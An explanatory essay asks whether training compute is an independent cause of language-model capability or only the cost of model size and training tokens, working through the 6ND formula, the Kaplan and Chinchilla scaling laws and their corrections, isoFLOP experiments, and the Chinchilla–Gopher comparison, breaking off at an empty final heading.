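# Training compute: the cost of producing an AI model, or an independent cause of its capability?

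## What training compute is, and two ways to read it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication, and a large language model of 2026 can take more than 10²⁴ (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Models trained with more compute have tended to be better, so many graphs of AI progress put compute on the horizontal axis, as if adding compute made models improve. But the usual equation for how models improve uses the size of the model and the amount of text, and compute enters only as the number of operations those two require. It is therefore an open question whether compute itself makes models capable or is merely the amount of calculation needed to produce capable models. Both forecasts of AI and large investments depend on the answer.

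### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts little by little. N stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens the model processes in training. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) includes repeats in D, so ten passes over a collection of 100 billion unique tokens make D equal to 1 trillion. A good part of the disagreement about compute depends on this distinction between total and unique tokens.

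Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69 and one in twenty gives about 3. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have had a loss of about 10.8. No model reaches zero loss on ordinary text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

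Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is different from its capability, meaning the tasks it can do. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) points out that the clear scaling laws concern loss on one particular body of text. A general scrape of the internet contains a lot of gossip and little advanced mathematics, so a model can keep getting better at predicting it while its mathematics improves very slowly. Training on text closer to the desired skills lets a much smaller model learn them.

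Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows a power law, in which multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by the same other factor. With enough data, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The curve drops and then flattens on ordinary axes, but it is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where each equal step is a multiplication (1, 10, 100). The straight line is easy to extend and also easy to misjudge. For compute, when it is used as efficiently as possible, the exponent is −0.050. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. This is partly why Toby Ord counts the growth of compute as a cost in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025).

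These curves are fitted to data and are not laws of nature. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that their exponents need not be universal, and that even the power-law form may be an artefact of how researchers fit the curves.

### Where 6ND comes from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying large tables of parameters by the numbers that represent each token. For each parameter, the computer multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running total. Processing one token, called the forward pass, therefore takes two operations per parameter, or 2N operations for a model with N parameters.

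Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in a University of Washington lecture, break this into two derivatives. One is with respect to the parameter itself, and the optimizer uses it to adjust that parameter. The other is with respect to the number that came into the layer, and the layer before needs it to work out its own adjustments. Each derivative takes another multiplication and another addition per parameter, so the backward pass costs 4N. Adding the forward pass gives 6N per token, and over D tokens

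C ≈ 6ND.

The formula 6ND is an approximation. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that the first layer needs only one of the two derivatives because no layer comes before it. This hardly matters in a deep network. A bigger omission is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that attention adds a fraction equal to the context length (how many tokens the model handles at once) divided by twelve times the model's width. With a width of 1,600 and a context of 1,024 tokens, that is about 5%. With the same width and a context of 100,000 tokens, attention would take about five times as much compute as everything else, so 6ND suits training on fairly short passages.

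Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Only the parameters that process a token add to its compute, so N in the formula has to be the number of these active parameters. According to FriendliAI's *GLM-5*, Z.ai's model GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and its pre-training (the initial stage of predicting text) covered 28.5 trillion tokens. That works out at 6.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 1.3×10²⁶, about nineteen times as high. An earlier model in the series, GLM-4.5, had 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 23 trillion tokens, which gives 4.4×10²⁴ FLOP. From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5, total size more than doubled, while pre-training compute rose by roughly 55%.

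Because C is a product, very different runs can have the same C. Training 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6×10²² FLOP, and so does training 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The smaller model is trained on 100 tokens per parameter and the larger on one. In use, the smaller model needs about 20 billion operations per token and the larger about 200 billion. Nobody could work out from the figure 6×10²² alone which run took place or how good the resulting model was.

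### Operations, dollars and energy

C can also be calculated from the hardware. EleutherAI, a research group, writes it as the speed the chips actually achieve multiplied by the time they run. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and uses 40% of that capacity for useful work. A run of 6×10²² FLOP then takes about 42 hours. If poor software lowers utilisation to 20%, the run takes about 83 hours, the rental bill doubles and the electricity bill rises. Model size, tokens and C stay the same, so there is no reason to expect a different loss.

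*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) builds its argument on this gap. In Lu's account, scaling laws use "logical compute", the work that the model's mathematics implies, and the time and energy needed to carry it out depend on a separate efficiency term. Lu measures logical compute against a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, and so treats the saving from a mixture-of-experts design as better efficiency. Counting only active parameters treats the same saving as lower C. Either convention works if used consistently. Dollar cost is a less direct measure of compute, because a company with a flat budget can still train with more compute every year if chip prices fall.

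### The cost reading and the lever reading

On the cost reading, compute is only what it takes to train a model of a given size on a given dataset with a given procedure, and those three things cause the model's capability. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives this reading its clearest mathematical form. It treats the loss as a function of model size N and training tokens D alone, calls compute "a deterministic function" of the two, and looks for the lowest loss among all the pairs that require a given amount of compute C. Compute limits the choice of N and D and contributes nothing else. The paper does not argue for a view about causes, but taken literally, its set-up implies that compute would achieve nothing without a good model or data to use it on, and that training the same model on the same tokens with less compute would lose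 no capability.

A more radical version comes from jbetker (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. After training many generative models, jbetker had the impression that quite different designs end up behaving alike if they train long enough on the same data. jbetker concludes that the dataset determines what a model is, and that everything else is a means of delivering compute. The post offers no measurements, and it restricts the claim to models "with enough weights and training time". That means enough compute, so the argument still leaves compute some role in a model's capability.

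On the lever reading, compute is itself an input, and increasing it raises capability largely however one spends it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for this in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Since 2017 he has held the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which says that clever techniques matter little and a few basic inputs matter a lot. His list of seven starts with raw compute, followed by the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling. The remaining two items concern numerical stability. He wrote the hypothesis up with game-playing systems and robotics in mind as well as text. This breadth is the best argument for the lever reading, because more compute seems to have helped under several quite different training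 procedures, and an equation in N and D describes only one. Beren accepts that scaling works this widely, but objects that people then cite the precise laws as support in cases the laws do not cover.

Amodei's list, as he recalls it, does not include model size. But since C ≈ 6ND, compute and the number of tokens processed together determine the number of parameters. His first two items may therefore give much the same information as N and D, and part of the dispute may be over which pair of variables to use.

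### What "independent" can mean

People who ask whether compute is an independent cause of capability are usually asking several things at once. One is an algebraic question about whether C can vary while N and D stay fixed. If D counts processed tokens, it hardly can, apart from details like context length or designs that send each token through the same layers more than once. This doesn't establish the cost reading, because the identity that makes C a function of N and D equally makes N a function of C and D, so it can't show which of them is a cause.

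If D counts unique tokens instead, C can vary independently of N and D, because a model can train on the same text more than once. This explains how Kaplan and colleagues could list model size, dataset size and compute as three factors. Their standard run was 250,000 steps of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 131 billion tokens, which is nearly six passes through a training collection of about 22 billion. Later accounts still list three factors, but define them in ways that don't let compute vary independently. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* names compute as a third key factor and in the same sentence makes it proportional to the product of the other two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, asks students to predict the effect of raising one of the three "while holding the others fixed", but defines D as all the tokens the model trains on. That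 definition makes the task impossible, because doubling N with D fixed also doubles C.

A separate question is whether adding compute causes capability to rise when the other inputs stay the same. Nobody can add compute in general. An engineer has to make a specific change, such as enlarging the model, adding more text, or running another pass over the old text, and each of these is a separate intervention that also raises C. I think this supports the cost reading less than it seems to.

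An economist may find that bigger school budgets raise exam results, even though teachers do the teaching, provided that schools spend the extra money in roughly sensible ways. The lever reading needs compute to work like that, with gains that depend on how much is used and only weakly on how it is used. Experiments can test this, and the result may hold over one range of scale and fail over another. It certainly has preconditions. Beren concludes that "Scaling is not an operation but a regime" after describing many ways it can fail, including a poor objective, an optimizer that stops making progress and data with too little left to learn. Several items on Amodei's list address the same problems, so their views are closer than their slogans suggest.

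Firms often choose the compute budget, C, directly or nearly so. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that developers tend to know their compute in advance, from the number of chips they have and how long they want to use them, and fit N and D to that. Their paper therefore treats compute as a constraint but has developers settle it first, which is consistent because a budget can be set before deciding how to spend it. Strictly, a firm chooses chips, power and time, and Lu's efficiency term determines how many operations it gets from them. Other choices also affect the split between N and D, including who will run the finished model, according to Jie Tang of Z.ai in Latent Space's *Death of Params*. The sums are large enough to make even a believer in compute careful. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's explanation that Anthropic spends more cautiously than its rivals because a slight miscalculation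 could sink the company.

A forecaster who accepts the lever reading can extend the trend in compute and predict future capability from it. Under the cost reading, the forecaster also has to predict data and training methods, and uses compute mainly to check what developers can afford. For an investor, the lever reading implies that buying chips is close to buying capability, while the cost reading implies that chips are worth buying only if the firm also has the data and methods to use them. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, whom Willison (2023) quotes, called the predictability of scaling "a powerful tool for driving investment". How confident investors should be in that predictability depends on which reading is right.

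The most direct evidence comes from experiments that hold C fixed and vary how developers use it, or hold the data fixed and increase C. Records of released models and company spending cover far larger systems, but compute, data, methods and money all grew together, so it is hard to attribute gains in capability to any one of them.

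## What the equations say: how a compute curve follows from a law without compute in it

The usual scaling equation has no compute term, but it implies a smooth curve of loss against compute, much like the ones on graphs of AI progress. Deriving the curve takes a few lines of algebra and helps to show what such a curve can be evidence for.

### The equation and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues write the loss as

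L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where ^ means "to the power of". E is the floor, the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms together make up the reducible loss. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the equation to the results of many training runs.

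Hoffmann and colleagues explain that the data term covers two shortcomings: the model takes a limited number of optimisation steps, and it sees only a sample of all text. Their runs mostly used fresh text, so more steps always meant more text and the fit could not separate the two. This makes little difference when predicting the loss of similar runs, but it matters for the view that compute is only a cost, because some of the benefit attributed to data in the equation may come from doing more calculation.

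The constants in the original paper turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the paper's charts by reading the position and colour of each dot, and found that the reported equation fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up. The paper had also rounded its results. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to inflate the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected equation is

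L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The standard error is about 0.02 for each exponent and 0.03 for the floor. For B it is 1,293, more than half the estimate, so the value of B is not very informative on its own.

### Finding the best split

Suppose a developer can afford C operations and wants the lowest possible loss. Training takes about 6ND operations, so choosing N also fixes D at C/(6N). Putting that into the equation gives

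L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β.

A larger model makes the second term smaller. It also makes the third term larger, because the same compute now covers fewer tokens. At the lowest point the two effects of a small change in N cancel out, so the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

In words, at the best split 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Combining this condition with 6ND = C gives the best model size and the best number of tokens:

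N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)),

D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

With the corrected constants, G is about 0.12 and the two exponents are 0.51 and 0.49, so parameters and tokens should each grow roughly as the square root of compute. For C = 6×10²⁴, the best choice is about 240 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion tokens, or 17 tokens per parameter. That is close to the ratio of 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their model Chinchilla, whereas their original constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found that its practical advice still applied.

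The last step is to put N* and D* back into the equation for the loss. Both reducible terms then shrink as the same power of C, so they add up to a single term:

L*(C) = E + K·C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α+β).

K combines the remaining constants and is about 2,710. The exponent κ is 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute (2^(1/κ)). This figure is fairly sensitive to the fit. It falls to about 40 if both exponents are raised by one standard error, rises to about 60 if both are lowered by one, and is 88 with the original unrounded constants.

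Adding the two terms is also an assumption. In the additive form, a given increase in tokens lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. *Skaling* (2026) tested a form in which the two inputs interact. On one large collection of runs, the interacting form had an error of 0.47 when predicting the loss of models larger than those in the fit, against 1.48 for the additive form. For runs far beyond the fit in both model size and data, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46. The choice of form affects the numbers more than the argument, because any equation in which loss falls as N and D increase gives a compute curve by the same minimisation, though the curve may not be an exact power law.

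### Forty-nine times or a million times

The 49-fold increase and the million-fold increase that follows from Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 refer to different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve without a floor, so their million-fold increase halves the whole loss. The 49-fold increase halves only the part above the floor of 1.82. With that floor, a loss of 2.35 could never halve, because 1.18 is lower than any model can reach.

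Leaving out the floor also makes the exponent look smaller. Extra compute lowers only the reducible part of the loss, so the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is κ times the reducible share. At a loss of about 2.5, that share is 28%, and the slope is 0.28 × 0.178, or 0.050. The slope shrinks further as the loss approaches the floor, so the line bends. Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, noticed such a bend in Hoffmann and colleagues' chart and took it to mean that returns were even worse than a power law. He is right about the total loss, but a floor alone can produce the bend even when the reducible loss follows a power law.

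Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, looked for the rest of the explanation in how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into the numbers the network works on. These are a tiny share of the total in a large model, but half of it in a model of about 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' equation to generate artificial results for 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range, left out the embedding parameters and fitted a curve with no floor. The exponent was 0.069. The comparable figure from Kaplan and colleagues is 0.057, which they found before correcting for batch size.

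Pearce and Song call the two studies roughly reconciled. The exponents are close, but at values this low a small difference has a large effect. Halving the loss takes about 23,000 times the compute with an exponent of 0.069 and about 190,000 times with 0.057. Some of the gap remains, and they list differences in data and network design that may account for it.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their line had to level off somewhere. They calculated that at about 9×10²³ FLOP it would fall below the lowest loss their law for data allowed. The loss at that crossing was about 1.7, which they suggested might be close to the true unpredictability of text, though they warned that the crossing's location could be off by a factor of ten either way. The 1.7 figure is near the floor of 1.82, but the two are hard to compare because they are based on different vocabularies and texts.

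### A curve of best cases

The compute curve describes only runs that split their compute well between model size (N) and training data (D). *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, notes that the compute-only form does not cover "the suboptimal (N,D) points". The full equation covers them too. The runs below all use about 6×10²⁰ FLOP and fall within the range of the original experiments, which was 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens.

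| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 500 billion | 0.63 | 0.11 | 2.55 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.36 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| 2.1 billion (best) | 47 billion | 0.27 | 0.26 | 2.35 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 0.16 | 0.46 | 2.44 |

Near the best split, the exact choice hardly matters. According to the equation, a model half or twice the best size does as well as a well-split run with about 16% less compute. A model ten times too large or too small wastes more than 80% of its compute. This tolerance is probably the best support in the equations for the lever reading. For a given recipe, knowing C is almost enough to predict the loss, as long as developers stay within a factor of about two of the best split.

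Extra compute has a limited effect if a developer uses it to increase only model size or only the number of training tokens. At the best split between the two, each accounts for about half of the reducible loss. Increasing either one without limit while the other stays fixed therefore removes only about half of that loss. A 49-fold increase in compute, split well between them, achieves roughly the same reduction.

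A more extreme example shows a larger gap in loss at the same compute, but it is less reliable. With 6×10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train 10¹² parameters on 10¹² tokens, for which the equation gives a loss of about 1.93, close to the minimum of 1.92 for that compute. The same compute could train a single parameter on 10²⁴ tokens, for which the equation gives about 484. That cannot be a real prediction, since assigning every token equal probability gives a loss of only about 10.8. Even the first model has about 60 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, and the second is nowhere near any experiment. A single parameter would obviously learn next to nothing, but the equation is not evidence for that.

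It is unclear how far such an equation can be trusted beyond its data. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no agreement on how many orders of magnitude a fit can cover. Only 13 of the papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

Extrapolating to other ratios of tokens to parameters is also risky. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted equations to runs with a fixed ratio and then predicted the loss at other ratios. The mean R², a score on which 1 is perfect prediction, was 0.78 for Hoffmann and colleagues' form and 0.50 for Kaplan and colleagues' form. Extrapolation is difficult because N, D and C all rise together if every run uses, say, 20 tokens per parameter, which makes their effects almost impossible to separate. For the same reason, it is harder to isolate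 the effect of compute using models from developers who closely follow the advice on splitting it.

The curve is also specific to a training recipe. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, compared optimizers on models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The widely used optimizer AdamW needed up to 40% more compute than their new one, ADANA, to reach the same loss. With the same N and D, ADANA produced a better model. Neither the equation nor the compute curve has a variable for the optimizer, so the difference can only appear as a change in the constants.

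The best split of compute between model size and data can also vary with the kind of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same equation to models that generate text by gradually removing noise. The exponents were similar to those of ordinary language models, but the best split used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data and a correspondingly smaller model. A developer who switched between the two kinds of model but kept the old split would therefore get less from the same compute.

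### One curve, read in two directions

A furniture maker who turns wood and labour into chairs can ask how many chairs a given budget will produce, or what the smallest budget is for a given number of chairs. Both questions lead to the same combinations of wood and labour. Economists call this duality, and it applies here with compute as the budget. Solving the compute curve for C gives the least compute that reaches a loss L:

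C*(L) = (K/(L − E))^(1/κ).

Reaching a loss of 2.0 then takes about 2.5×10²³ FLOP, and reaching 1.9 takes about 2.1×10²⁵, or 85 times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues draw their best-split line through the point on each contour of equal loss that needs the fewest operations, so the line gives the least compute needed for each loss as well as the lowest loss for each compute budget. The curve looks like the effect of an input when compute is on the horizontal axis, but with loss there instead, it looks like a list of compute requirements.

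The minimisation also gives the amount by which the best loss would fall if the compute budget grew by one unit. This is the Lagrange multiplier on the budget constraint, and here it equals κ(L* − E)/C. With a budget of 6×10²⁰ FLOP, 1% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.001, and at 6×10²⁴ FLOP it lowers it by about 0.0002. Since 1% of the larger budget is 10,000 times as many operations, the reduction in loss per added operation is about 52,000 times smaller there.

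A positive multiplier does not prove that compute is an input in its own right. The furniture maker's money also has a positive marginal value, even though money is not part of a chair. The comparison gives the cost reading little support, though, because, as with school budgets, more money can still lead to more chairs.

The absence of C from the original equation doesn't settle whether compute is a cause, because the version used in the minimisation contains C instead of D and makes exactly the same predictions. A smooth curve of loss against compute will appear even if compute has no effect beyond those of model size and tokens, so such a curve is not evidence for a separate effect. Only interventions can show whether compute is a cause, and the equations summarise the ones researchers have already made.

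### Compute that buys speed

The equations assume that developers use their operations reasonably well. Developers can waste operations by choosing the wrong batch size, which is the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the parameters, so training needs fewer steps. Past a certain point, though, the extra accuracy adds little, and the model has to process many more tokens to reach the same loss.

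Kaplan and colleagues describe this trade-off for a model that trains until it reaches some chosen loss. If S is the number of steps and T the number of tokens processed, then

(S/S_min − 1)(T/T_min − 1) = 1,

where S_min and T_min are the fewest steps and the fewest tokens that could possibly suffice. The critical batch size is T_min/S_min. Training at that size takes twice the minimum of both. At ten times that size, it takes only 1.1 times the minimum number of steps but 11 times the minimum number of tokens. Going from the first to the second therefore multiplies compute by 5.5, cuts the number of steps by 45% and leaves the loss where it was. A developer might still do this to save time, because steps have to follow one another while many chips can share the work of one batch.

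This is about as close as possible to changing compute while keeping the model and the data the same. If D counts only unique text, both runs can have the same N and D even though one uses 5.5 times as much compute. If D counts processed tokens, it also rises 5.5-fold, so C ≈ 6ND still holds. But Hoffmann and colleagues' equation would then wrongly predict a lower loss for the run with more compute, because the equation holds only for runs with sensible batch sizes.

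Kaplan and colleagues therefore distinguish C, the compute that a run used, from C_min, the least that would have reached the same loss with a model of that size. The two are related by

C_min = C/(1 + batch size/critical batch size).

Most of Kaplan and colleagues' runs used batches of 524,288 tokens. By their formula, the critical batch size grows as the loss falls, from about 94,000 tokens at a loss of 5 to about 1.1 million at a loss of 3. A run that stopped at a loss of 5 could therefore have reached it with only 15% of the compute it used, and one that stopped at 3 with 67%. Correcting for this waste changed the compute exponent from 0.057 to 0.050, and they recommend using the corrected trend for predictions.

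This counts against a strong lever reading, in which operations improve a model more or less regardless of what they are, because operations beyond C_min only shorten training time. Someone who favours the lever reading can reasonably reply that the claim was always about C_min. But C_min is by definition the least compute needed to reach a result, which is very nearly how an economist would define a cost.

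### Logical compute

Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, derives the compute curve the same way and uses C to mean logical compute, as distinct from the energy used to carry it out. The energy needed to reach a given loss L is then proportional to (L − E)^(−1/κ) divided by the efficiency in operations per joule.

Lu also calculates how fast loss would fall if a developer used the same amount of energy every year while efficiency kept doubling. The result depends heavily on the exponent κ. If efficiency doubles every two years, the reducible loss takes about 29 years to halve with the 0.063 used in Lu's chart, and about 8 years with 0.178. Lu's formula has a floor, but 0.063 is much closer to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent without a floor than to 0.178.

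Separating logical compute from energy rules out the crude idea that electricity or money improves a model directly, but it doesn't favour either reading of C. Logical compute is still 6ND for a dense model, so one can regard it as an input or as the computation that N and D require.

Lu's better argument for treating compute as fundamental is that the law has stayed useful while architectures, number formats and chips have changed. If the same relation holds across many ways of calculating, perhaps the amount of calculation is what matters. But Lu's definition guarantees part of this stability, because it counts the savings from mixture-of-experts designs as efficiency. Such improvements can never count against the law, so its survival through many of them is weaker evidence than it seems. A fairer test would count the operations each design performs and check whether equal counts give equal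 losses.

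## Experiments that fix compute and vary how it is spent

If compute made models better however developers used it, two training runs with the same number of operations would produce about equally good models. Researchers can test this by holding compute (C) fixed and changing the number of parameters (N). Since C ≈ 6ND, a larger model must train on fewer tokens (D).

### The isoFLOP design

In an isoFLOP ("equal compute") experiment, researchers choose a compute budget, train models of many sizes until each has used up that budget, and plot the final loss against the number of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for nine budgets from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOP, with models of up to 16 billion parameters. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, which they estimated by fitting a parabola to the losses. They then fitted a power law to the nine minima and found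 that the best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.51, where C is the compute budget.

Beren gives an intuitive reason to expect a valley. A model learns common patterns first and rarer ones later, until it runs out of capacity or the signal becomes too weak compared with the noise. A model too small for the compute budget runs out of capacity, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it learns the rarer patterns.

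Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated N* in two other ways, training more than 400 models in all. In one, they trained each size of model for four lengths of time and picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, which gave an exponent of 0.50. In the other, they fitted the equation for L(N, D) and got 0.46, with an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that intervals this narrow would require more than 600,000 runs. Their corrected constants give 0.51, so the three methods now agree. Two further isoFLOP experiments, on another collection of web text and on computer code, also supported growing parameters and tokens about equally.

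If it made no difference how developers spent compute, the curves would be flat instead of valley-shaped. The experiments therefore rule out the most literal version of the view that compute is a lever on capability. A milder version could still be right if the valleys are shallow enough.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their result at a much larger scale. Their company, DeepMind, had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for the compute used to train Gopher. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

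| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 5 examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
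| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla scored higher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. It scored lower in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

The two budgets were only roughly equal. With the parameters and tokens in the table, 6ND is 5.0×10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9×10²³ for Chinchilla, or 17% more. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) uses slightly different token counts and gets 5.46×10²³ and 5.63×10²³, a gap of 3%. Even the larger gap is too small to explain the result. According to the corrected equation, 17% more compute would lower the loss by about 0.004 at this scale, while the predicted difference between the two models is 0.026.

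Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer, AdamW, which Hoffmann and colleagues found to improve the loss, a slightly different tokenizer, and a different mix of the same data. They warn that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen parts of the language-modelling tests, so they put more weight on tests like MMLU. They also had only two runs of this size to compare. The smaller isoFLOP runs support the same conclusion without these complications, so the better split of compute between model size and training text was probably the main cause of Chinchilla's better results.

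Under the corrected equation, the best model size for this compute budget is about 72 billion parameters, almost exactly Chinchilla's size. Gopher was about four times too large, and a run that divided compute better between model size and training data could have reached Gopher's loss with roughly half the compute.

### Why the first estimate was so different

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had found that N* grows as C^0.73. They advised that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' result implies increasing both about 3.2-fold. If the right exponent is 0.50, a developer who starts at the best split but follows 0.73 will train a model 1.7 times the best size after a tenfold increase in compute, about 5 times after a thousandfold increase, and about 24 times after a millionfold increase.

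Hoffmann and colleagues think the advice to favour larger models came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and the loss improves as they do. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, planned for about 130 billion tokens, and included loss readings from partway through. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was worse than in a run planned to end there. This made short training look less effective than it is.

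Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out embedding parameters, which also distorted the exponent for loss against compute. In small models, the number of non-embedding parameters grows faster than the total. By Pearce and Song's approximation, when non-embedding parameters grow 100-fold, from 1 million to 100 million, the total grows only about 21-fold. Their simulation of the original study gave an exponent of 0.78 for N*. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

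Leaving the embeddings out of a parameter count is a systematic error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that additive and systematic errors in parameter counts were the most harmful, because they could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters appear to change with scale.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the original law on two datasets and then removed its errors. They found three:

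- The compute count left out the network's last layer, which turns its output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This overlaps with Pearce and Song's explanation.
- The warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, was too long for small models.
- The optimizer's settings needed separate tuning for each scale.

Once they corrected all three, their results agreed closely with those of Hoffmann and colleagues. They also found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential.

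In July 2026 Diogo Almeida, who worked on optimising language models at OpenAI when the original study came out, returned to the learning-rate explanation in a blog post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, and called the error a bug. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, sets out his argument. Models of every size trained on the same number of tokens, about 130 billion. The learning rate fell towards zero near the end of each run, so progress levelled off and the models seemed to have learned all they could. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the schedule hardly affected their results, which was true for runs of that fixed length but not for the unlimited data that the law was supposed to describe. Almeida admits that he also missed the problem at the time.

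The experiments so far count against the learning-rate schedule as the main cause. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, an essay replying to the Chinese report, points out that Porian and colleagues recovered the newer law even with a constant learning rate. Pearce and Song tried four ways of setting the learning rate and got exponents between 0.46 and 0.58, all far below 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implied that switching from a single planned training length to several, as they had done, should lower the exponent, but in these tests it rose from 0.46 to 0.49. The models tested were tiny, so the schedule may matter more at larger scales, but miscounting and poor tuning seem enough to explain the gap.

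### What the mistake cost

Most large models of the period trained on about 300 billion tokens, including GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion). Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, which took about 8.6×10²³ FLOP, 46% more than Chinchilla. Chinchilla still did better on LAMBADA and on three of the four common-sense tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues report both models' scores.

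A developer who looked only at loss against compute would have had trouble noticing the mistake. Loss kept falling as budgets grew, and the plot didn't show how each budget was split between model size (N) and training data (D), so the developer couldn't see from it that a smaller model could do better on the same budget. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes scaling laws as essentially a way to decide that split.

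However, at Gopher's scale the mistake wasted about half the compute. That is a lot of money but only one doubling of compute, and models improved despite it. This is roughly what one would expect on a moderate lever reading.

### The case for total compute

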